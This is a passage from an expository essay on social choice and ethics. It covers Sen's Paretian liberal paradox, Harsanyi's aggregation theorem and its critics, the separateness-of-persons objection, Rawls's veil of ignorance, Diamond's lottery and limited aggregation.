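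His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

- Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
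- Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
- Both men prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so by the Pareto condition "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

Each outcome ranks below another, so the group has no best option. Giving up independence doesn't help, because the argument never uses it.

Many critics have replied that Sen misdescribed freedom. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't rank outcomes. Prude and Lewd each have the right to decide whether to read the book themselves, and a group ranking can apply only to what their choices leave open. This removes the contradiction. Prude declines to read, Lewd reads, and nobody has to declare that outcome best. But both men would have preferred Prude to read instead, so anyone who accepts Nozick's reply must allow rights to block something everyone wants.

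Early critics of *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* also objected to Sen's definition of liberalism, and Sen replied in print that they were disputing a definition rather than the theorem. Changing the definition doesn't always avoid the conflict. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) found that Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom faces a version of the same paradox.

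The two men could make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. If they agreed freely, this would give both what they prefer without violating anyone's rights. But Prude would be tempted not to read the book and Lewd to read it in secret, so someone would have to check what each man reads in private.

Another response is to count only self-regarding preferences, as Dworkin's argument against external preferences suggests. Both men want Prude rather than Lewd to read the book, but partly because of how each thinks the other should live. If each considers only his own reading, Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it. Both then prefer that Lewd rather than Prude reads it, so the Pareto condition supports the outcome that their rights produce. On this view, a unanimous preference is a reason to think an option is better for a group only if it reflects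 what each member would gain.

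## Combining utilities: Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Ruth ranks the clinic first, the library second and the park third, but her ranking doesn't show whether she likes the library almost as much as the clinic or barely more than the park. We can find out by offering her gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between the library for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the clinic and a 30% chance of the park. If we set the clinic at 1 and the park at 0, the library is worth 0.7 to her. Another voter with the same ranking might be indifferent when the chance of the clinic is 10%, which would make the library worth 0.1 to him.

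These numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A person has them if her preferences over gambles meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two gambles. Second, if she prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. Third, if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of something else into both doesn't change that. Fourth, no outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

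Someone who meets these conditions ranks gambles by *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain why by replacing each outcome with an equivalent lottery. Suppose a swimming pool is worth 0.3 to Ruth, and the town tosses a coin between the library and the pool. To her, the library is as good as a 70% chance of the clinic, and the pool is as good as a 30% chance. The toss is therefore as good as a 50% chance of the clinic, so its utility is 0.5, halfway between 0.7 and 0.3.

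### What Harsanyi proved

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi applied the same theory to groups. His aggregation theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy expected utility theory.
2. The group's preferences over the same gambles also satisfy it.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

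The theorem says that the group's utility W is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities U, plus a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The weights affect how the group ranks options, but the constant b doesn't. The three conditions allow weights to be zero or negative. For example, a group whose utility is Ruth's minus Tess's meets the third condition, because it is indifferent whenever both women are, but it counts every gain for Tess as a loss.

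A stronger Pareto condition prevents this, as Mongin (1994) sets out in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. If the group finds one gamble at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If the group also strictly prefers the first gamble whenever everyone finds it at least as good and at least one person strictly prefers it, we can choose weights that are all positive. Economists call the two requirements together Strong Pareto.

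The weights may still not be unique. Suppose Sam's utility always equals Ruth's plus Tess's. A group that counts Ruth and Tess twice each and ignores Sam then ranks everything as it would if it counted all three once. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, ruling this out requires that for each person there be a pair of gambles between which only that person has a preference.

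Unlike Arrow's theorem, Harsanyi's original result concerns one given set of preferences. Sen objected that the weights might therefore change whenever people's preferences did, whereas a utilitarian counts everybody equally whatever their preferences. Mongin responded by proving a version in which the same weights apply to every set of utilities. This version requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities that people assign to those two.

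### Why the group has to add

We can see where the sum comes from with only Ruth and Tess and three outcomes:

| Outcome | Ruth's utility | Tess's utility |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each woman has an expected utility of 0.5 from a coin toss between x and y and gets 0.5 from z, so both are indifferent between the toss and z, and the group must be too. Because the group also follows expected utility theory, its utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for x and y, so its utility for z must be as well. If the group values x and y at 1 each, it must value z at 1.

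This leaves no extra value for equality. A group might value z at 1.2 because of its even division, but it would then prefer z to the coin toss even though neither member does.

An egalitarian can object that the toss and z are not equivalent, because the toss is certain to leave one woman with everything and the other with nothing, while z is certain not to. As Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, someone who thinks equality valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. An egalitarian of this kind could still accept the condition for outcomes that are certain. Others reject expected utility theory for groups, as the economist Peter Diamond did on grounds of fairness.

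Gustafsson and Kowalczyk extend the reasoning to any outcome that gives Ruth a utility of *a* and Tess a utility of *b*. Here we assume *a* and *b* are between 0 and 1, and set the group's utility to 0 when both women get 0.

1. Toss a coin between (a, b) and (0, 0), or toss it between (a, 0) and (0, b). Either way, Ruth has an even chance of *a* or nothing and Tess an even chance of *b* or nothing. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the group is too.
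2. The group's utility for (a, b) is therefore its utility for (a, 0) plus its utility for (0, b).
3. Ruth is indifferent between getting *a* for certain and getting 1 with probability *a*. If Tess gets 0 in both cases, the group must be indifferent as well. Its utility for (a, 0) is therefore *a* times its utility for x. Likewise, its utility for (0, b) is *b* times its utility for y.
4. If the group's utilities for x and y are *w* and *v*, its utility for (a, b) is wa + vb.

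The derivation assumes that we can combine any fortune for Ruth with any fortune for Tess. Harsanyi used a similar assumption in 1955 without stating it, though later proofs do not need it. The addition comes from the arithmetic of probability. A coin toss separates two benefits that Ruth and Tess would enjoy together into two possible cases, with one of them benefiting in each, and we add the value of each case weighted by its probability.

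### Equal weights need a common unit

The theorem does not require the weights *w* and *v* to be equal. We can make them equal by changing units, but this does not change how the group treats anyone. Suppose the group gives x a weight of 1 and Tess's utility, y, a weight of 0.1. If we divide all Tess's utilities by ten, both weights become 1 and the group maximises a plain sum, but it ranks the options as it did before.

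Rescaling one person's utilities can also change which outcome has the larger equal-weight total, as it did in the vote between A and B. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only if one unit of Ruth's utility represents the same gain as one unit of Tess's.

If we can tell when Ruth and Tess are equally well off, we can get equal weights from impartiality, the condition that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. So an outcome with Ruth at a high level and Tess at a low one is as good as the reverse. Since the group adds utilities, it must count Ruth's rise from the low level to the high one as exactly as large as Tess's. This holds for any two levels, so the same scale fits both women.

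Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem already contains comparisons between people's gains. John Broome argued that it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a group ranking that we judge to be fair. Jacob Nebel has argued that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. This seems right, because a group with weights of 1 and 0.1 would have the same preferences whether it believed that Tess gains little from y or simply cared less about her. Harsanyi himself claimed that a rational and impartial person must act *as if* she compared people's gains, even if she doesn't know enough to do so objectively.

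### What each rule needs to know

In Sen's framework, adding utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero, because only people's gains and losses are compared. A *maximin* rule picks the outcome where the worst-off person is best off. Applying it requires comparing people's levels of utility, such as whether Ruth is worse off than Tess.

We can find out which comparisons a rule depends on by changing the numbers and checking whether the chosen option changes. Suppose option P gives Ruth a utility of 2 and Tess a utility of 7, while option Q gives them 5 each.

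| Change to the numbers | P (Ruth, Tess) | Q (Ruth, Tess) | Higher sum | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 7 | 5, 5 | Q | Q |
| Add 10 to Ruth's | 12, 7 | 15, 5 | Q | P |
| Square all of them | 4, 49 | 25, 25 | P | Q |

Adding 10 to Ruth's numbers doesn't change her gains but makes her look better off than Tess, so only the maximin choice changes. Squaring all the numbers keeps everyone's levels in the same order but changes the sizes of the gains, so only the choice based on the sum changes. The Borda rule doesn't need to compare levels or gains between people, because it uses only each person's ranking of the options.

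The theorem leads to a sum rather than to maximin because of how the group itself ranks gambles. D'Aspremont and Mongin consider a group that ranks options only by people's utilities. The third condition of expected utility theory requires that mixing the same chance of something else into two options leaves their ranking unchanged. They prove that the group meets this condition exactly when its ranking stays the same after adding a different constant to each person's utilities and after multiplying everybody's by the same positive number. Adding different constants can change the maximin ranking, so a group that follows maximin violates expected utility theory.

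Everyday comparisons are usually about gains. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which of his friends would enjoy it most. To decide, he doesn't need to know which friend is happiest. He also argues that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparisons of levels must accept comparisons of gains. If Ruth on a bad day is as well off as Tess on a bad day, and the same is true of their good days, then the rise from bad to good is equally large for both.

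### How to compare two people's gains

If everyone had the same tastes, Ruth could tell how much a concert is worth to Tess by considering how much it would be worth to herself. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, so Harsanyi supposed that one function, the same for everybody, takes a person's circumstances and psychological traits and gives her utility. He admitted that we know little about this function and will make serious mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but he pointed out that these judgements can be mistaken without being meaningless.

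Harsanyi allowed that some comparisons may be impossible, such as deciding whether admirers of an obscure form of abstract art really enjoy it or only deceive themselves. More generally, psychological laws that explain choices don't fix a common unit of utility by themselves, because a function that gave utilities ten times as large to people with Tess's traits would explain all her choices equally well.

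Another proposal, which Ng defends in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If a change raises Tess's happiness by fifty such steps and Ruth's by ten, Tess gains five times as much. This provides a common unit, but it assumes that welfare consists in happiness and that a barely perceptible step is worth the same to everyone. Someone who notices finer differences would then gain more from the same rise in income.

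Health economists sometimes ask how many people must receive a small benefit to equal the value of one person receiving a larger one. If curing ten people of a mild illness is as good as curing one person of a severe illness, each cure of the mild illness counts for a tenth as much. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method assumes that benefits to different people add up, so it can't justify adding them.

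Another option is to scale each person's utility from 0 to 1, which made the sum agree with the vote between A and B. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) reports that Brandl (2021) derived a sum of utilities scaled this way from conditions on the group's preferences. Such a result can show which unit goes with which conditions, but it can't establish that Ruth and Tess are equally well off when each gets what she most wants and so scores 1.

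### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Even with a common unit, the utilities that the theorem adds up may not measure welfare. We inferred Ruth's utilities from her attitude to gambles, and a cautious person may refuse a gamble even when it offers more welfare on average. Sen wrote that the theorem gives us "only linearity" rather than utilitarianism, because it has no independent measure of welfare to add up.

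Suppose we did have such a measure, running from 0 to 100 for everybody. Ruth and Tess are each indifferent between 25 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. The gamble offers 50 units on average, so each would give up as much as 25 units on average to avoid the risk. On the scale from 0 to 1, their utility for 25 units must be 0.5. One formula that fits is a tenth of the square root of welfare.

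The numbers for x and z could then describe the following lives:

| Outcome | Ruth's welfare | Tess's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| z | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1 |

With equal weights, the group is indifferent between x and z, though x contains twice as much welfare. The group is *prioritarian* rather than utilitarian, which means that it gives more weight to a gain in welfare the worse off the recipient is. So the theorem leaves no extra value for equality of utilities, but it may leave some for equality of welfare.

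John Weymark added that even the straight-line formula depends on a choice of numbers. If we squared Ruth's utilities, they would still rank every outcome in the right order for her. But we would then need a different formula to work out her preferences over gambles, and the group's utility would no longer be a weighted sum of the individual numbers. Since her preferences are the same either way, Weymark thought the linearity had no significance. His survey, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), made the objection better known.

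Harsanyi never really answered Sen's objection. He accused Sen of following a utilitarian formula while refusing to call it one, which he described as a "camouflage operation". But the formula isn't utilitarian if the utilities don't measure welfare.

Broome suggested a missing premise, which he called Bernoulli's hypothesis: one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives her at least as much welfare on average. On this view, Ruth should value the even chance of 0 or 100 units as much as 50 units for certain, so her utility is a linear function of her welfare. As Broome acknowledged, the hypothesis looks implausible. It implies that risking everything one has on a double-or-nothing coin toss is just as good as keeping it.

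There is an indirect argument for neutrality towards risk. Together with impartiality, Harsanyi's conditions imply that everyone's utility depends on welfare in the same way, so there must be one correct attitude to risk for everybody, and neutrality seems the least arbitrary. I don't find this very convincing, because people differ in how cautious they are. A defender has to say that the theorem concerns which gambles are good for people rather than which ones they prefer, and that many people misjudge which are good for them.

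Greaves thinks Sen and Weymark were asking a question without a definite answer. In her example, people moving cube-shaped packages through doorways ask whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the width, but not if it means twice the volume. The movers can rank the packages by size without settling which meaning is right. Similarly, early utilitarians could say which of two lives went better, but may never have settled what makes one gain twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi could reasonably use gambles to settle it, and utilitarianism is then true in the sense he gave it, provided that his conditions hold and people's units are comparable.

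Greaves's reply answers a critic who has no other measure of well-being. But someone who measures happiness by counting barely perceptible steps already knows what it means for one gain to be twice as large as another, and may find that Harsanyi's group doesn't maximise happiness measured that way. Greaves's conclusion about the older use of the word "well-being" is tentative. She also accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem establishes at most a weighted sum.

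Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give a more formal reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They accept Sen's demand for an independent measure and imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare on that measure. They assume she can extend her ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove from this and some technical assumptions that utility must rise in step with welfare for every person.

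An observer who adds up welfare thinks it equally good for Ruth to have 100 units and Tess 0, for Tess to have 100 and Ruth 0, or for each to have 50. If she also meets Harsanyi's conditions, she ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities, and the tie between the first two outcomes makes the weights equal. Under the square-root formula, 50 units give each woman a utility of about 0.71, so the even division has a total of 1.41 and the other two have 1. She would then have to rank the even division higher, which contradicts her view that all three are equally good. So no observer who adds up welfare can meet Harsanyi's conditions if people have these utilities.

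A critic can reverse this argument by saying that if people are cautious about welfare, a utilitarian cannot accept all of Harsanyi's conditions, and Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption is false. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi could hardly deny that his own conditions apply to utilitarians, and that neither Sen nor Weymark based the objection on rejecting those conditions. Their argument therefore answers Sen well on his own terms, though they admit that the weights may still be unequal. It gives a prioritarian no reason to become a utilitarian, because she never accepted the observer who adds up welfare.

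However, the theorem constrains prioritarians who accept its conditions. The extra weight they give to the worse off must match the caution used in judging whether a gamble is good for a single person. They can't hold both that Ruth should be neutral about risks to her own welfare and that the group should favour an even division of welfare.

### When everyone agrees for incompatible reasons

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) consider two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to being killed. If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight.

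Both men are at least this confident, so both favour the duel, and under the usual Pareto condition society should favour it too. But one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. They can't both have an 85% chance of winning, so at least one of them is badly mistaken.

Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. The men agree to the duel because their opposite beliefs offset their opposite preferences about the outcome. Harsanyi's patient Ron also chose against his own interest because of a false belief, but nobody else's choice seemed to confirm his. Here, each man's agreement makes the duel look as if it benefits both.

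The example also explains why economists found that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have different beliefs. Suppose society adds up the two men's utilities. Whatever it believes about who will win, it expects a total of −4 from the duel and 0 without it, so it can't endorse what both men prefer. More generally, if we keep the full Pareto condition, we usually can't combine different people's beliefs and utilities unless one person is a dictator.

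Gilboa and colleagues respond by applying the Pareto condition only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The coin toss between x and y qualifies, so Harsanyi's derivation still works. They prove that the restricted condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are weighted sums of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The two sets of weights may differ. Society may still allow the duel under this condition, but not on the grounds that both men agree to it.

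This excludes more than it has to, because two people may disagree about probabilities and still be right that they would both gain. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes that unanimous preference should count if a single belief would justify everyone's preference. The reasoning is that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. If Ruth swaps an apple for Tess's pear because each prefers the other's fruit, the swap passes the test. The duel fails it, because each man needs more than a five-in-six chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile, and no single belief gives both men that chance.

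*Bayesian social aggregation* points out that agreement about probabilities can also be misleading when people have different private information. Suppose a parcel is in a red, blue or green van. Ruth knows that it isn't in the red van and Tess knows that it isn't in the blue one, and each thinks the remaining two are equally likely. They are offered a bet that gives each woman 1 if the parcel is in the red or blue van and takes 0.5 from each if it is in the green one. Both give the green van a probability of one half, so both want to accept. If they shared what they know, they would realise that the parcel is in the green van. Even the restricted Pareto condition would support accepting the bet, so a group should pool its members' information before relying on their agreement.

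### What the theorem adds to Mill

Mill took the addition for granted, but Harsanyi derived a sum from conditions that do not mention addition. Anyone who thinks, as Moore did, that a whole's value may differ from the sum of its parts' values now has to say which condition is wrong.

But the conditions are about a group preference, and self-interest doesn't supply one. Ruth, Sam and Tess can each satisfy expected utility theory while their majority preferences over the clinic, the library and the park form a cycle. D'Aspremont and Mongin attribute Harsanyi's group preference to a moral observer, meaning anyone who takes a moral point of view and forms preferences distinct from her personal ones. Sidgwick's egoist can ask why she should form such preferences, or why she should act on them when they conflict with her personal ones.

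Ruth can even accept Harsanyi's 1955 conditions. If she proposes her own preferences as the group's, they satisfy expected utility theory, and she is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, because that includes her. The theorem then represents the group's preferences as a weighted sum of utilities, with a weight of 1 for Ruth and 0 for everyone else. Strong Pareto excludes this, since it requires Ruth to favour a gain for Tess when she herself loses nothing. But she could satisfy strong Pareto by giving Tess a weight of one in a million. To make the weights equal, she has to agree that it doesn't matter which of them is better off. This is Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe", and she can pursue her own happiness without adopting it.

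## Whether the larger total is better for the group

Suppose Ruth agrees to count Tess's gains the same as her own, and all three voters accept the numbers in their original vote. Option B gives Tess 5 and option A gives Ruth and Sam 1 each, so B has the larger total. Ruth can still deny that B is better for the group, because she and Sam give up 2 between them and get nothing back. This complaint would make no sense within a single life, because someone who gives up 2 this year to gain 5 next year receives the gain herself.

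### One life and many

The philosopher John Rawls made this difference central to his case against utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). He thought utilitarianism seems natural because people extend to society a principle that suits one person. They imagine a perfectly sympathetic spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own, combines them into one system, and allocates resources as a shopper spends a budget. Because this merges many people into one, Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers now call this the separateness of persons objection.

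Sidgwick had also called the distinction between persons real and fundamental, but he thought it supported egoism. Rawls used it to argue against judging what is best for a society by the total. He argued that the right principle for governing something depends on what kind of thing it is, and that a society consists of different people with different aims.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that people's willingness to endure a dentist's drill to avoid worse pain later doesn't justify imposing losses on some people to benefit others more. The patient who endures the drill is also the person who avoids the toothache, whereas society is not a being that suffers a loss and then enjoys the gain. In his view, taking something from one person for the sake of others uses that person and benefits the others, and talk of an overall social good hides this. He also imagined *utility monsters*,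 who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If Tess gained 100 units of utility for every unit that Ruth and Sam gave up, the total would be largest when Ruth and Sam had nothing.

Rawls and Nozick drew very different political conclusions from the same premise. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* attributes this to their different ideas of what matters about being a person. Nozick held that forcing someone to contribute to another's welfare can violate her rights. Rawls allowed economic inequalities only if they serve everyone's interests, which can mean taxing the rich heavily. The philosopher David Brink has pointed out that this too requires uncompensated sacrifices. So a follower of Rawls can't reject B merely because Ruth and Sam go uncompensated.

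### What utilitarians reply

In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) argue that anyone who insists on compensation for every loss is claiming a veto over anything that leaves her worse off. Few people think they have such a veto, since most accept some taxes that pay for help to strangers. We can also weigh gains against losses without picturing society as one large person. A contributor to *Reading Nozick* (1981) dismissed that picture as silly and wrote that we need only the common belief that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar harm. But Taurek questioned that belief when he asked for whom five deaths are worse than one.

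Another worry is that utilitarians treat people as containers for welfare. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. The total will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels as indifferent as she would between a $20 bill and two tens. A utilitarian can explain that her indifference is a mistake because each victim's welfare is a separate good. She should feel torn, since whichever victim she saves, she has something to regret for the other's sake. Likewise, an art lover may be right to smother a fire with one painting to save five others, and still mourn the one she lost.

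This reply distinguishes being comparable from being interchangeable, and I think it answers the charge about Connie's attitude. It doesn't address Ruth's complaint, which wasn't about whether Tess would regret her loss.

Parfit questioned whether repayment within a life is straightforward. On his view, a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions. Ruth at twenty and Ruth at eighty may have few such connections. In that case, the old woman's comfort is a poor repayment for the young woman's hardship. In *Comments*, Parfit (1986) held that compensation between moments of one life is as problematic as compensation between people.

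A utilitarian would like to conclude that, since we already add up gains and losses within a life, we may also add them up between lives. But we could equally conclude that we should be more careful about adding them up within a life, and doubt that a happy old age makes up for a miserable childhood. Parfit had already noticed in *Reasons and Persons* that his view could support either conclusion. It may give principles of fair distribution less weight, because the boundaries between people are less deep, or a wider scope, because the principles now apply within lives as well.

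### Choosing without knowing who one will be

People can be repaid in advance for a possible loss if they choose before knowing who they will be. Suppose Ruth had to choose between A and B without knowing whether she would be Ruth, Sam or Tess. B would give her a one-in-three chance of gaining 5, and A would give her a two-in-three chance of gaining 1. B is worth 5/3 to her on average and A only 2/3, so B is a good gamble even though nobody will repay her afterwards if she loses.

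Harsanyi built a second argument for utilitarianism on this idea. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, and who would take on that person's tastes along with their circumstances. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set out the two principles it needs. One situation is better than another exactly when a rational observer of this kind would prefer it, and when she supposes that she will be Ruth for certain, she must rank things as Ruth does. If she also follows expected utility theory, she values a society of *n* people at

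(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is its average utility. The comparison between people comes from the observer herself. To put Ruth's and Tess's utilities on one scale, she has to judge how good it would be to be Ruth at her best and worst, and how good to be Tess at hers.

With a fixed population, average welfare and total welfare always rank societies the same way. The rankings can differ when the population changes. Thirty people with a welfare of 2 each have a larger total than ten people with 5 each, but anyone who expects to belong to one of these groups would rather join the ten. Rawls thought that people choosing for themselves would therefore prefer the average, and he considered it the more plausible utilitarian rival to his own view.

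Suppose half the people in one society have positions worth 10 and half have positions worth 1, while everyone in another has a position worth 5. Harsanyi's observer prefers the unequal society because its average is higher, at 5.5. Rawls described a similar choice in an *original position*, where people choose the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents, class and aims. They want the worst position they might end up in to be as good as possible, so they choose the equal society, where it is worth 5 instead of 1.

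They disagree partly about whether the parties should assume an equal chance of ending up in any position. Rawls observed that the parties behind the veil have no evidence of how likely each position is. They could assume an equal chance only by the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. Rawls assumed that the parties would discount such probabilities because their choice is momentous and will bind their descendants, and because they can avoid most of the risk by choosing principles that guarantee their liberties and a reasonable standard of living.

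A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the equal chance is a stipulation representing the idea that everybody counts equally, not an estimate. That seems right, but then the observer's choice can't persuade someone who thinks counting people equally means protecting each of them. On Moehler's (2018) reading, Rawls rejected equal chances on moral grounds, to protect the separateness of persons, while Harsanyi accepted them because he was committed to an impersonal social interest. Each man's conclusion therefore depended on a view about fairness that he had already built into the veil.

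Caution does not fully explain the difference. If 10, 5 and 1 measure welfare, and the observer's utility is the square root of welfare, her expected utility is about 2.08 in the unequal society and 2.24 in the equal one, so she chooses equality while still maximizing expected utility. Rawls noted that a high enough aversion to risk brings the average principle close to his own. But if the numbers are already von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they include her caution, and discounting the 10 again would count it twice. A party who protects only the worst position would still turn down an even chance of 1,000 or 4.9 for a certain 5.

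Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that judging choices by their worst possible outcome leads to absurd decisions. A New Yorker with a dull job would have to refuse a wonderful one in Chicago if he had to fly there, because the plane might crash. When used to distribute goods, the rule would also discriminate against anyone fortunate. If a hospital has one dose of an antibiotic, the rule gives it to a pneumonia patient who is already dying of cancer rather than to one who would recover with it and live for decades.

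Rawls (1974) replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he offered reasons for the first that do not rely on the second. So the New Yorker's flight isn't a counterexample to maximin as a standard of fair distribution. The antibiotic case is a better counterexample, though Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions and not for single decisions in a hospital.

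Rawls also considered a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness in their society, and that he would have agreed to the average principle behind the veil even at the risk of becoming a slave. Rawls thought the slaves could not object that nobody ever made such an agreement, because his own original position is just as hypothetical. They have to show that people behind the veil would reject the average principle.

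Edgeworth thought that maximising the total each time would probably serve every individual best over a long series of decisions, since anyone who lost on one occasion would win on others. Rawls answered that this works only if there are many small, independent decisions and the gains fall at random. When a country ends tariffs on imported food, for example, industrial workers get cheaper bread, but landowners may lose their position for good.

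### Diamond's lottery

An equal chance can also matter after we know who everybody is. A hospital has one kidney, and Ruth and Tess need it equally. The doctors can give it to Ruth outright or toss a coin. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Tess a chance she would not otherwise have, and most people would agree with him.

For Harsanyi's group, the outcome in which Ruth gets the kidney is exactly as good as the outcome in which Tess does. If the group follows expected utility theory, a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either, so tossing a coin to decide who gets the kidney is no better than giving it to Ruth. Diamond accepted the theory for one person's choices but thought that a society should also care about how it distributes chances.

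Harsanyi replied that those who act for other people should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs. He also doubted that the toss adds anything, since we can think of birth as a lottery that has already given everyone an equal chance of being Ruth. This is correct from behind the veil, where an observer who might be either woman has a 50% chance of the kidney whether or not the doctors toss a coin. But Tess already knows that she is Tess, and she may reasonably say that an imaginary lottery before she was born is no substitute for a real one now.

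Diamond's view has a problem too. Suppose the doctors toss the coin and Ruth wins. They can now give her the kidney or toss again, which looks like the choice they began with, so if a toss was better then, it seems it should be better now. The natural answer is that the situation has changed because Tess has had her chance. A defender of Harsanyi can use that answer too. If "Tess goes without after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Tess goes without because the doctors passed her over", the group can prefer the toss and still follow expected utility theory. But it then has to count unfairness as part of what makes an outcome bad, and if only people's welfare counts, unfair treatment has to make Tess's life go worse.

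### Many small benefits against one great harm

Taurek also thought the right response in his rescue case was to toss a coin between saving the one and saving the five, which gives each of the six an equal chance of living. He cared about the five, but he thought each of them had as much to lose as the one, and that nobody stood to lose five times as much.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the greater number without adding up people's claims. If a rescuer must choose between two sides with one stranger on each, tossing a coin is fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses the coin, she does just what she would have done without him, and he can complain that his life made no difference. So his claim breaks the tie. Critics have answered that his claim breaks the tie only when we consider it together with his companion's, which looks like combining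 claims.

Scanlon had good reason to avoid adding up gains and losses across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he described Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. We can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that many people are enjoying. Scanlon thought we should help Jones, however many people are watching. If the hour of pain reduces Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and the interruption reduces each viewer's by 1, leaving the match on produces more total welfare once there are 1,001 viewers.

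Under a strict version of Scanlon's approach, we compare individual people's claims in pairs and help whoever has the strongest. This explains why we should help Jones, but it goes wrong in other cases. Parfit compared giving five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer and giving fifty more years to one adult. The strict version favors the adult, whose individual benefit is larger, but that choice would be terrible. Parfit therefore explained the transmitter room case by giving priority to people who are worse off. Jones is much worse off than the viewers during that hour, so each unit of benefit to him counts for more. The children are also badly off, so their benefits can count heavily and still add up.

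However, giving Jones priority only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh his pain. If each unit for Jones counts a thousand times as much as a unit for a viewer, a million and one viewers are enough. Anyone who thinks that *no* number of viewers could justify leaving Jones in pain needs a different theory.

Defenders of *limited aggregation* say that claims add up only if they are strong enough compared with the claims they compete against. In Alex Voorhoeve's influential 2014 version, a claim is strong enough if the person making it could reasonably care more about their own loss than about a stranger's greater one. Someone may perhaps save their own leg rather than a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Saving enough people's legs can therefore outweigh saving one life, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

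The problem arises when claims have several different strengths. Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to keep a leg 25, and a claim to avoid a broken finger 5. Suppose also that a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side.

- Ten legs outweigh one life, by 250 to 100.
- Sixty fingers outweigh ten legs, by 300 to 250.
- One life outweighs sixty fingers, because the fingers do not count against it.

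This is the same kind of cycle as in the example of the clinic, the library and the park, but it arises within a single moral theory rather than from the votes of different people. Voorhoeve accepted that what we should choose may depend on which other options are available. That is a serious concession, since a theory of what is best for a group would normally rank two options the same way regardless of the other options.

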